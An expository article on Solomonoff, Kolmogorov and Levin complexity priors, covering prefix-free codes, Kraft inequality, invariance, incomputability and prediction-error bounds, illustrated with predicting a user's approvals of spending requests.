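# Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Levin complexity priors over hypotheses about agents

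## Programs, bits and hypotheses about agents

A complexity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program and gives longer programs less weight. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a theory of prediction based on this idea in 1964. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed program length as a measure of complexity. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970, and later proposed a version that counts a program's running time as well as its length.

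Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the ideas behind complexity priors to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam, who advised keeping only the simplest. A complexity prior partly follows both, since it gives every program a weight above zero but gives long programs very little. Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, cites Leibniz, who argued in 1686 that a law as complicated as the data it covers explains nothing.

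Most work on these priors concerns data of any kind, such as digits or physical measurements. The same methods apply when the data come from an agent, such as a person whose decisions software has to predict.

### Strings and machines

A binary string is a finite row of 0s and 1s, and anything a computer can store is such a string. ASCII, an old standard for text, uses eight bits for each character, so the BASIC command BEEP takes up 32 bits. Programs are strings, and so are their outputs. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) sets up the basic prediction problem with a string that grows one bit at a time. Before each new bit, a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any problem of learning from experience can take this form.

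In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, for anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure, there is a Turing machine that can compute it. Some Turing machines, called universal machines, can simulate all the others, so a single fixed machine can run any program. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be a universal machine.

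The imitation works as follows in Chaitin's lectures. Suppose C is some special-purpose machine. The universal machine U first reads a prefix, π, that identifies C, and then reads a program p written for C. It produces whatever C would have produced:

U(πp) = C(p)

The prefix depends on C, and its length is the same for every p. So U can do everything C does, using programs that are longer by a fixed number of bits.

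The length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the program that expresses it on a chosen universal machine. This length depends on the machine, and so does Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

### Weights that do not add up to too much

The usual weight for a program of length l is 2^(-l), so a one-bit program gets 1/2 and a ten-bit program gets 1/1024. These weights can serve as probabilities only if their total is at most 1, but the total is infinite if every string counts as a program. There are 2^n strings of length n, each with weight 2^(-n), so each length adds 1 to the total, and there are infinitely many lengths. The theory of the 1960s had this defect, and Chaitin recalled that it took ten years to get it right (quoted in Salehi 2023, *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*).

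The fix is to allow only prefix-free programs, which mark their own end so that no valid program is the beginning of another. In Salehi's example, every program ends with the command END, which may appear nowhere else. Without this rule, the program BEEP is also the beginning of a longer program that beeps and then prints an error message, and a machine reading from left to right cannot determine whether to stop after the first command.

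Binary strings have no spare symbol to mark where a program ends, but the program's length can be encoded at the start. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a code of this type. The code starts with a run of 1s followed by a 0, and the number of 1s gives the number of digits in the length. The length comes next, and then the program. If lengths are written in ordinary binary, a five-bit program starts with 1110 (the length has three digits) and 101 (the number five). These seven bits of overhead are more than the program itself, but a thousand-bit program needs only 21.

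An example helps show why the restriction keeps the total down. *Uniquely Decodable and Instantaneous Codes*, a set of lecture notes (Roweis, 2005), uses four short codewords, 0, 10, 110 and 111, none of which is the start of another. Each codeword can be taken to cover the numbers on the line from 0 to 1 whose binary expansion starts with it.

| Codeword | Length | Weight | Stretch of the line |
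|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 |

The length of each stretch equals its codeword's weight. No two stretches overlap, because that would require one codeword to be a prefix of the other. Their total length therefore cannot exceed 1, the length of the line, and here it is exactly 1. The same argument proves the Kraft inequality, which states that the sum of 2^(-l) over all the programs in any prefix-free set, finite or infinite, is at most 1. The set 0, 1, 00 is not prefix-free, and its weights add up to 5/4 because the stretch for 00 lies inside the stretch for 0.

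The weights can also be interpreted as coin-flip probabilities. If a universal machine reads the results of fair coin flips one at a time, the chance that the flips begin with a particular program of length l is 2^(-l), and the sum of all the weights is the chance that the flips ever complete a valid program. Salehi objects to treating such sums as probabilities. Nobody can draw a finite string at random so that every string of length n has probability 2^(-n), since those probabilities would sum to infinity, and for a real programming language the total over valid programs is less than 1. The objection is correct about drawing a whole string at once, but it does not apply to flipping a coin until the machine stops reading. A total below 1 is also acceptable for a prior, because Sterkenburg's definition of a Bayesian mixture, a weighted average of many hypotheses' predictions, requires only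 positive weights whose sum is at most 1. Dividing every weight by the sum, as Salehi suggests, makes the total exactly 1 and keeps the ratio between any two hypotheses' weights the same.

### Evidence in the same currency

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence. In its odds form, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each factor of two becomes one bit.

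Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics guide, gives an example of adding up evidence in bits. A traveller expects either Andrew or Betty at the airport and thinks them equally likely, so the count starts at 0 bits. The car that turns up is blue, and Betty is half as likely as Andrew to bring the blue one, which subtracts 1 bit from Betty's count. Betty is four times as likely as Andrew to honk, so the driver's honk adds 2 bits. The car was there on time, which is twice as likely with Betty and adds 1 bit. The total is 2 bits in Betty's favour, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability that the driver is Betty is 80%.

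With a complexity prior the starting odds come from program lengths. One extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's prior weight, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. For hypotheses A and B, with lengths a and b,

log-odds of A over B = (b − a) + log2 [ P(data given A) / P(data given B) ]

so length and evidence trade off one for one. An observation twice as likely under A as under B makes up for one bit of extra length in A. The one exception to this steady bookkeeping is a hypothesis that gave probability zero to something that then happened. It loses infinitely many bits, and no later evidence can bring it back.

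The running example is a user who receives one spending request a day and either approves or refuses it. Software sees each request and tries to predict the answer, which it records as 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. The user follows a rule, H, which is to approve requests under a limit and refuse the rest. Suppose H takes 30 bits to encode. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has written H out for a particular universal machine. The real number would depend on the machine and on how many bits the limit takes to specify (1,000 takes fewer than 1,037.42 in most sensible languages). At 30 bits, the prior weight of H is 2^(-30), a little less than one in a billion.

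It takes surprisingly few observations to overcome H's low prior weight. Suppose a rival hypothesis, that the user decides by tossing a coin, has a length of 10 bits. It starts 20 bits ahead, with about a million times the weight of H. But H predicts each answer with certainty, while the coin hypothesis gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so each day adds one bit of evidence for H. The two are level after 20 days, and H leads by 1,024 to 1 after 30. A rule such as "approve everything" could be shorter still, but the first refusal would rule it out. The hardest rivals to eliminate are those that agree with H for a long time and depart from it later.

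### Three things a hypothesis about an agent can be

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has seen and done so far to its next action, or to probabilities of actions. Choosing by coin toss is a policy, and so is "approve requests under the limit, unless there have already been three this week". The most direct hypothesis about an agent is a program for its policy, which takes the agent's history as input and outputs an action or probabilities of actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) discusses a theoretical agent, Self-AIXI, that uses hypotheses of this form about itself. Self-AIXI keeps a Bayesian mixture of candidate policies and reweights each one by how accurately it predicts the agent's actions. The same method would work for predicting a user's decisions on spending requests.

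A policy program need not contain anything about what the agent wants. The second form of hypothesis does. It consists of a utility function, which scores outcomes or histories by how much the agent wants them, together with a planner, a procedure that turns those scores into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, work with reward functions, which score each action in each situation between −1 and 1. Their planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy:

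p(R) = π

where π is now the policy. All of the agent's rationality goes into p, and so do all its mistakes and biases. For the user, R might give 1 for approving a request under the limit or refusing one over it, and −1 for the opposite. A planner that always picks the action with the higher score then yields H.

For a rule as simple as H, this is probably a roundabout way to reach the same 1s and 0s. It is more useful where good behaviour is complicated but the goal behind it is simple. The rules for what counts as winning at chess are short, while a list of good moves for every position would be enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, and more robustly when circumstances change. If the user's employer abolished the limit, H would give no guidance, whereas a hypothesis that the user cares about staying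 within a budget would still give some.

Different pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same policy. One user may want to protect the budget and reason well about how to do it, while another doesn't care about money and applies the rule out of habit, but both approve the same requests. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows the whole policy. This observer would learn nothing from watching further and still wouldn't know what the person wants.

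In the third form, the hypothesis is a program for a whole world that includes the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of this kind. The standard theory separates an agent's policy from its environment, whereas each hypothesis here is a "universe" that describes the agent and its surroundings together. Simpler universes get more weight. A universe with similar agents tends to have a shorter program than one with dissimilar agents, because the program can reuse parts of its description. For example, if two people in an office follow the same rule, a program for the office can describe the rule once and use it twice.

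The universes of Meulemans and colleagues already yield predictions of one agent's actions and perceptions, but a raw simulation of a planet contains billions of people and no indication of which one matters. It needs a pointer, the part of the program that picks out one agent or one data stream inside the simulated world. A program that numbers eight billion people needs about 33 bits to name one of them, because 2^33 is roughly 8.6 billion, and more bits to separate that person's approvals from everything else they do. On the illustrative figures, the pointer alone is longer than the whole of H. A world program can still be worth its length when there is a great deal to explain, because it encodes the laws of the world once and can then account for many agents and their surroundings. The pointer may also be shorter than a serial number if the agent has a conspicuous feature that is easy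 to describe.

People want a prior over agents to lead to accurate predictions of what an agent will do next, after a reasonable amount of watching. They also want the hypotheses that end up most probable to reveal what the agent is trying to achieve. Finding H would give accurate predictions for as long as the user keeps to the rule, but it would reveal little about the agent's goal.

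## Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program

Infinitely many programs express a rule such as H, and most of them contain useless padding. Kolmogorov complexity uses the shortest. For a string x,

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

where U is the chosen universal machine and p is a prefix-free program. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program does much better than copying it out.

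### Three people and one definition

Solomonoff reached this idea first. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that he was looking for a general theory of inductive reasoning. In a report of November 1960, he gave a sequence the probability 2^(-n) if its shortest binary description had n digits. The report went to every Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff explains that the shortest program only approximates the probability he wanted, which also depends on longer programs.

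Kolmogorov came to the definition from information theory. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968; first published in Russian in 1965), he asked how much information *War and Peace* contains. The usual theory of information needs a probability for each possible message, and he doubted that it made sense to treat the novel as a random draw from a set of possible novels. The length of the shortest program that outputs the text can be defined without such a set. From 1968 he credited Solomonoff in print, but the quantity is still named after Kolmogorov.

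Gregory Chaitin, then an undergraduate in New York, wanted to define a patternless sequence. In *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (1966), he imagined a scientist who records every second whether a closed system emits a ray of light. If the scientist's best theory is a table of all the observations, the sequence is patternless. The shorter the program that reproduces the observations, the more pattern they have. Chaitin added in a footnote that he had since learned of Kolmogorov's paper, which had essentially the same definition.

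### Plain, prefix-free and conditional complexity

The definitions of the 1960s allowed any string to be a program, and the resulting measure is now called plain complexity. An n-bit string has plain complexity at most n + c, where c is the length of an instruction to print whatever follows. Requiring programs to be prefix-free raises this upper bound to n + K(n) + c, where the extra K(n) bits encode the string's length. Chaitin proved in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975) that most strings come close to this bound.

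The extra bits keep the total weight finite. In 1960, Solomonoff needed an additional factor of (1 − ε)^k for strings of length k to achieve this. The extra bits also let programs follow one another on a single tape, because the machine can tell where each one ends. A program for x followed by a program for y therefore gives a program for the pair, so K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y) + c for some constant c.

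Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Kolmogorov defined it first and treated K(x) as the special case in which y is trivial. It is the natural version for predicting a user. Suppose the amounts requested are patternless and half of them fall under the limit. The 1,000 answers then look like 1,000 coin flips, and K(answers) is at least about 1,000 bits. But K(answers|requests) is at most about 30 bits, because H computes the answers from the requests.

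Chaitin's 1975 paper defines conditional complexity slightly differently, giving the machine the shortest program for y instead of y itself. That program contains a little more information than y, since its length is K(y), and K(y) can't be computed from y alone. With this change, the complexity of a pair equals the complexity of one member plus the conditional complexity of the other, up to a constant. Without it, the error can grow roughly as the logarithm of the string's length, which hardly matters for a rule as short as H.

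### What a change of machine can cost

The invariance theorem limits how much K depends on the machine U. Let V be another universal machine, and let p be the shortest program for x on V. Some prefix π makes U imitate V, so U outputs x when it reads π followed by p. That program need not be the shortest one for x on U, but the shortest one cannot be longer. Hence

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of π

and π is the same for every x. Exchanging the two machines gives the inequality in the other direction. So the two complexities of any string differ by at most a constant, and for a string of many millions of bits the constant is usually a rounding error.

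For short strings, the additive constant can determine which hypothesis has the shorter program. Chaitin's 1975 proof uses a universal machine that counts the 0s before the first 1 and, if there are i of them, simulates machine number i on a list of all machines. This prefix adds i + 1 bits. Suppose machine number 1,000 is V, which has convenient instructions for office rules, and that on V, H takes 30 bits and the coin-toss hypothesis takes 10. The invariance theorem then guarantees only that H takes at most 1,031 bits on Chaitin's machine and the coin-toss hypothesis at most 1,011, so either could be shorter there.

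Complexity can differ even more between universal machines when one is deliberately awkward. If r is a million-bit string with no short program on U, we can build a machine that prints r when it reads 0, and runs p on U when it reads 1 followed by p. This machine is universal, and the shortest program for any string is at most one bit longer on it than on U, but the complexity of r falls from about a million bits on U to one bit on the new machine.

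Kolmogorov knew about the problem. He thought it meaningless to ask about the information in a string as short as 0110, and expected that reasonable choices of machine would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That precision is good enough for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but hundreds of bits is many times the length of H. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, is more permissive. He counts 100 as a constant of reasonable size and perhaps even 2^30 (128 megabytes, if measured in bits), but not 2^500. How badly this dependence on the choice of machine damages a prior based on K is contested.

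### Most strings have no short program

There are 2^n strings of n bits. If a string can be shortened by more than c bits, it has a program with fewer than n − c bits. The number of binary strings that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n − c − 1) = 2^(n − c) − 1

and each of them outputs at most one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty. This holds on every machine, since the argument only counts programs and never looks at what they do.

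The same count shows why a short rule that fits the data is evidence that the answers aren't random. There are fewer than 2^31 programs of 30 bits or less. If the user decided by tossing a coin, the chance that any of these programs would reproduce all of the first 50 answers is less than 2^31 / 2^50, or about one in half a million. With only 20 answers, one of these two billion or so programs could easily fit by luck, because there are only about a million possible sequences of that length.

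### The price of a whole number

Hypotheses about agents are full of whole numbers, such as spending limits and dates. In binary, n has about log2 n digits. With the self-delimiting code that starts with a run of 1s, the number 1,000 takes 19 bits, of which ten are its digits and nine are overhead. A million takes 31 bits. Hutter gives the general bound

K(n) ≤ log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + c

No prefix-free code can remove the overhead for every n. If each number's codeword were exactly log2 n bits long, its weight would be 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The Kraft inequality requires the weights to sum to at most 1. So K(n) is at least log2 n for most numbers.

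A few enormous numbers nevertheless have very short programs. Written out in the same code, 2^1,000,000 would take 1,000,042 bits. A program can store just the exponent, which takes 31 bits, and add a short instruction to raise 2 to that power. More generally, applying a computable function f to a number adds at most K(f) + c bits to its complexity, however much bigger the number becomes. By the counting argument, such numbers are rare, and nearly all numbers of about the same size as 2^1,000,000 need about a million bits each.

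The code needs at most 27 bits to pick out any of the roughly 36,525 days in a century, which is less than the assumed length of H. Some special days have shorter programs, though at most 1,023 of them can have programs shorter than ten bits. Remote dates can also have short programs. Day 2^1,000,000 takes only about a dozen bits more than an ordinary day next year, plus the instruction for taking powers.

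### Why no program computes K

No program can take an arbitrary string and output its complexity. The proof resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number not nameable in under twelve words". That phrase seems to name the number in only ten words.

Suppose that a 5,000-bit program computed K. A slightly longer program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above a million, which must exist by the counting argument. This search program needs 5,000 bits to compute K, perhaps 500 for the search, and 31 for the number one million. It would therefore print, using only 5,531 bits, a string that has no program of a million bits or less, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K would not avoid this, because we can raise the threshold too, and the number of bits needed to state it grows only logarithmically. Chaitin gave essentially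 this argument in 1966. One can escape the English version of the paradox by blaming the vagueness of "nameable", but "has a program of this length" is exact, so the assumption that K is computable must be false.

One can still approximate K from above. The procedure runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on. Whenever a program halts with output x, the procedure records its length if it is the shortest so far. The recorded length never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). In general, nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can determine whether it will halt. Producing a 30-bit program for H proves that K(H) is at most 30 bits, but proving that no 29-bit program for H exists is generally much harder.

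Kolmogorov pointed out another drawback, that K ignores running time. A string may have a very short program that takes an absurdly long time to run. Levin's later measure includes running time.

### The prior 2^(-K)

With K in hand, the prior weight of a hypothesis h is

w(h) = 2^(-K(h))

where K(h) is the length of the shortest program that computes h's predictions. Each hypothesis is represented once, by its shortest program, so the Kraft inequality keeps the total at or below 1. Since K can only be approximated from above, these weights can only be approximated from below. Finding a shorter program for H would raise its weight.

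Hutter shows that no other prior with a short program can improve on this one by much. If a 100-bit program computes another prior, that prior gives no hypothesis more than 2^(100 + c) times the weight this one does, where c is a constant. On a log scale, the difference is at most 100 + c bits, however complex the hypothesis is.

The prior also gives exact rules a weight above zero, which some standard priors do not. In Laplace's classic treatment, the user approves each request with some unknown probability, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. After n approvals and no refusals, the probability that the next k requests are all approved is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). So after 1,000 approvals in a row, the chance that the next 1,000 requests will all be approved is about even, and the hypothesis that the user approves everything forever stays at probability zero. Under 2^(-K),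 that hypothesis starts with a positive weight, and an unbroken run of approvals can make it probable.

A verbatim list of the user's first 1,000 answers takes 1,021 bits in the self-delimiting code, plus a short instruction to read it out, while H takes 30 bits. Both give probability 1 to every answer so far, so the evidence doesn't change their relative weights. Because H is about 991 bits shorter, its weight remains about 2^991 times that of the list.

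The list is shorter than H when there are few answers. A list of ten takes 19 bits, 11 fewer than H. Ignoring the instruction to read out the list, the two are equal in length at 19 answers, and H is shorter from the 20th answer on. The list also has no answer for day 1,001. Predicting that answer requires a further rule, such as a coin toss or H itself, and the program for that rule adds to the list's length.

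## The Solomonoff prior and its prediction guarantee

The Solomonoff prior, M, predicts a user's next answer using all the programs that fit their past answers, not just the shortest. A program only a few bits longer than the shortest may fit those answers equally well but make the opposite prediction. When the data come from a computable source, M's total prediction error provably stays within a fixed limit.

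### Random bits on the input tape

The definition uses a universal monotone machine. Such a machine reads its input from left to right, writes its output from left to right, and can never erase what it has written. It need not halt, so a program that prints 1s for ever is acceptable. If the input consists of fair coin flips, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(-length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

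A program for x is minimal if the machine would not yet have written all of x without the program's last bit. Solomonoff (2003) includes this condition in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* to prevent double counting. If the machine has already written x after reading 1011, the inputs 10110 and 10111 also produce x, but their weights are already included in the weight of 1011, which is 1/16.

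M behaves differently from 2^(-K) because x only has to be the beginning of the output. A program that prints exactly n approvals and halts has to specify n, and most large numbers take many bits to specify. But a program that prints 1s forever contributes the same weight to M after ten approvals as after ten million.

The sum also covers hypotheses that involve chance, although every program in it is deterministic. Suppose an instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output takes c bits. The input bits after it are random, so programs that begin with this instruction contribute 2^(-c) × 2^(-n) to every string of n answers. A coin-toss hypothesis of length c would contribute the same amount. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, makes the general point that probabilistic hypotheses are averages of deterministic ones and need no separate terms.

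### Hypotheses with missing probability

M can also be written as a mixture of semimeasures. Under an ordinary probability measure μ, the probabilities of a string's two continuations add up to the probability of the string, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A semimeasure only has to satisfy μ(x0) + μ(x1) ≤ μ(x). M itself is only a semimeasure because some programs print five answers and then run forever without printing a sixth. Their weight counts towards the string of five answers but not towards either of its continuations.

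The mixture contains every lower-semicomputable semimeasure. "Lower-semicomputable" means that some program can produce estimates of each probability that only ever rise and that converge to the right value, though nobody may be able to tell how close they have come. With ν standing for each such semimeasure in turn, the mixture is

ξ(x) = sum of 2^(-K(ν)) × ν(x), over all ν

Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, explains that ξ and M are equal up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg presents an exact theorem, which states that M for any universal machine is a mixture of these semimeasures with computable weights, and that every such mixture is the M of some universal machine.

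Averaging only over computable probability measures would be more natural, but no program can list them. A program that has behaved like a measure so far may stall on some later string, and no algorithm can detect this in general. Levin solved this by including the programs that stall. A program can list this larger class, and the mixture over it is lower-semicomputable, so the mixture also belongs to the class.

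*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the sequence ends or as a defect in the predictor. The first reading sounds reasonable for a user who might leave the company. Sterkenburg objects that if the sequence could end, the bits could encode the ending, and he regards semimeasures as mainly a technical necessity.

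### How much the shortest program accounts for

Levin's coding theorem concerns a simpler relative of M. The discrete universal distribution, m(x), is the probability that random bits make a prefix-free machine print exactly x and halt. The theorem states that

K(x) = −log2 m(x) + a term that stays below a fixed constant

so m(x) and 2^(-K(x)) are equal up to a constant factor. Infinitely many longer programs also print x, but together they multiply the shortest program's contribution by no more than a fixed amount.

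The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) shows that an x with a large m(x) has a short program. It approximates m from below and, whenever the estimate for some x passes a new power of two, 2^(-k), reserves for x an unused interval of length 2^(-k-1) between 0 and 1. The intervals for each x add up to at most m(x), so they all fit. The longest has length at least m(x)/4, which leaves room for a codeword of at most −log2 m(x) + 4 bits. A universal machine can decode this codeword with a fixed number of extra bits.

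For M, the link between program length and probability is looser. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Levin conjectured that 2^(-Km(x)) would match M(x) up to a constant factor, but Péter Gács refuted this, as *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* recounts. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) gives the known limits on the gap between Km(x) and −log2 M(x). The gap exceeds any constant for infinitely many strings, but it is never more than about 2 log2 Km(x). When Km(x) is 1,000, the gap is at most about 20 bits, or a factor of about a million in probability. Along a typical sequence from a computable source, the gap stays bounded.

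Even a small gap can matter for prediction. Hutter shows that predicting from the single shortest program works for computable sequences but can fail when the data are noisy. Using 2^(-K) directly on strings fails altogether, because any program that prints x1 and halts becomes a program for x0 if we add a fixed instruction to flip the last bit. So K(x1) and K(x0) differ by at most a constant, and a million approvals in a row would not make another approval overwhelmingly likely. The weights 2^(-K) work when we put them on hypotheses and use the hypotheses to predict the strings.

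### Prediction as a ratio

After the answers x, the probability that M gives to the next answer b is

M(b|x) = M(xb) / M(x)

Suppose only three programs fit the answers so far, x. One is 10 bits long and prints 1 next. The other two are 12 bits long; one prints 0 next and the other stalls. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so M(1|x) = 4/6 and M(0|x) = 1/6. These sum to less than 1 because the stalled program's 1/6 goes to neither bit. Solomonoff normalised M by dividing M(x1) and M(x0) by their sum instead of by M(x), which gives 4/5 and 1/5.

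Normalising never lowers the probability of any string, so any result that relies only on a lower bound on M still holds. Solomonoff also showed that his normalisation method raises the probabilities as far as possible, which gives the smallest bound on prediction error. However, the normalised version is no longer lower-semicomputable.

In the running example, the user's answers depend on requests that somebody else makes. Solomonoff's 2003 paper has a version for this case, in which each hypothesis takes a question as input and gives probabilities for the answer, and nothing has to predict the questions. H is one of these hypotheses, with the requests as its questions.

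### Dominance

The proofs of accuracy all rest on dominance. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(-K(μ)) × μ(x), for every string x and every μ in the mixture

The same holds for M up to a constant factor. In bits, −log2 M(x) exceeds −log2 μ(x) by at most K(μ) plus a constant. If the user follows H, H assigns probability 1 to the record of answers, and the mixture assigns that record a probability of at least about 2^(-30), however long it gets. A model that treats each answer as a coin toss would assign a record of 1,000 answers a probability of 2^(-1,000).

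Dominance does not depend on where the data came from. Sterkenburg therefore describes it as a form of optimality, meaning that on any sequence, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any given member by at most a constant.

### The limit on total error

To get from dominance to accurate predictions, we do need an assumption about the source. Let μ be a computable probability measure that generates the answers. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

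sum over all t of E[ (M(0|past) − μ(0|past))² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) + constant

where "past" means the answers before step t and E is the average over the sequences that μ generates.

The proof compares M with μ using the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, ln(μ's probability / M's probability). At each step, the average of this logarithm for the next answer is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictions. Probabilities of successive answers multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total over n steps is the average of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) for the whole string. By dominance, this total is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, and dividing by two gives the bound.

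Suppose the user applies the limit but slips at random one day in twenty, and that this source takes 40 bits to describe. Ignoring the constant, the total expected squared error is at most 13.9, so the expected number of days on which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 is below 1,390, however long the user goes on answering. Because the total is finite, the error shrinks towards zero with probability 1. M still can't foresee the slips, and neither could someone who knew the source exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that if such a person makes E errors, M's expected number is E plus a term of order √E.

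### Thirty errors for a thirty-bit rule

When the rule involves no chance, we can count the errors directly. Each day, the predictor totals the weights of the surviving programs that approve that day's request and of those that refuse it, then predicts the answer with the larger total. If the prediction is wrong, all the programs that gave that answer drop out, so at least half of the surviving weight disappears.

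The total weight starts at 1 or less, so after n errors it is at most 2^(-n). H is never wrong, so its weight of 2^(-30) always remains in the total. There can therefore be at most 30 errors, ignoring constants. The probabilities that M gives to wrong answers add up to at most 30 ln 2, or about 21, because 1 − p is never more than −ln p, where p is the probability M gives to the right answer.

No method could improve much on this in the worst case. There are 2^30 rules that start with 30 arbitrary answers and approve everything afterwards, and each takes 30 bits plus a fixed overhead to describe. Any prediction method will be wrong on all of the first 30 days for at least one of these rules, and will make an average of 15 errors over those days across all of them. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that a yes-or-no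 answer can give the predictor at most one bit of information.

The 30 also depends on the universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that a sufficiently poor choice can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

### When the errors come, and what they cost

The bound does not require the errors to come early. Hutter writes in his paper on confirmation that after a fixed number of observations there is "no guarantee on the next instance". He calculates that after n approvals in a row, M's probability of a refusal next is 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program that stops approving at exactly that point has to specify n.

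The probability that M assigns to a refusal after n approvals jumps when n is simple. In the self-delimiting code, a typical number just above 2^20 takes 32 bits, while 2^20 itself, stored as a power, might take only 22. M would assign a refusal about a thousand times more probability after 2^20 approvals than after a typical number close to it. Hutter doesn't find this completely absurd, since people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. Such jumps can't be too large or too frequent, because their total is finite.

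Errors can also return after years of success. Solomonoff imagines a system that has answered many questions about algebra and suddenly gets questions about linguistics. A source that covers both subjects has a longer program, so the bound allows more errors. Similarly, describing a user who follows H for ten years and then adopts a new rule takes 30 bits for H, up to 27 for the date, and more for the new rule. M will probably be wrong on the first day that the two rules give different answers. The theorem permits this error, and it also permits errors at a moment that someone has chosen deliberately.

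Chernov and colleagues give a bound on future errors alone. After t observations, the expected total still to come is at most

(K(μ|past) + K(t)) × ln 2 + constant

The first term can fall quickly. In the paper's example, every observation is the same complicated picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound allows for millions of errors because the picture contains about 6.3 million bits. Once M has observed the picture, almost nothing remains to learn, and the new bound allows only a small constant number of errors. But the second term doesn't disappear. K(1,000) can be as much as 19 bits, so M could still make errors in predicting a user after 1,000 answers, even if those answers reveal the user's rule completely.

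The bound counts all errors equally, however serious they are. Hutter extends it to decisions, provided every loss lies between 0 and 1. For a rule as long as H, the total loss is then at most about 42. Applying this to money means using the largest possible loss from a single mistake as the unit. If that mistake is approving the wrong request, and it could cost a million pounds, the bound guarantees only that the total loss will not exceed about 42 million. That is too weak to protect someone who can afford to lose only one million.

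### Sources that are not computable

The guarantee also requires a computable source. A user who sees M's predictions and reacts to them may not be a computable source, because M is not computable. A predictor that is part of the world it predicts needs separate treatment.

Requests can keep the theorem from applying even when the user's rule is simple. Suppose we put requests and answers into one long string and use ordinary M to predict all of it. The requests may not come from a computable source, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to the string as a whole. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) study a very simple case, in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the one before. They prove that normalised M eventually predicts the even bits correctly but that M without normalisation can fail to, although normalisation hardly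 matters elsewhere in the theory.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that although the error on the predictable bits goes to zero, its sum can be infinite, even when the correct answer is always the same. Normalised M could assign each day's approval a probability approaching 1 while still assigning probability 1 to a refusal on some future day. The sequences that cause this are incomputable and have probability zero under every computable source, so they are unlikely to arise in practice. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, though the known bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program.

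Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that the sum of the errors themselves is finite if the predictor treats the requests as inputs. This is a good reason to use Solomonoff's question-and-answer version for the user. For patterns that involve chance, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that a modified predictor succeeds but leaves open whether the ordinary one does.

### Why no program can compute M

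The halving argument also proves that M is incomputable. Suppose some program computed M's predictions. A slightly longer program could run it every day and print an answer to which M gave a probability of at most 1/2. M's probability for the resulting sequence would then at least halve with every answer and so approach zero. But a program generates this sequence, so dominance keeps its probability above a fixed positive number, which is a contradiction. Leike and Hutter give this proof, and Sterkenburg traces the idea to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

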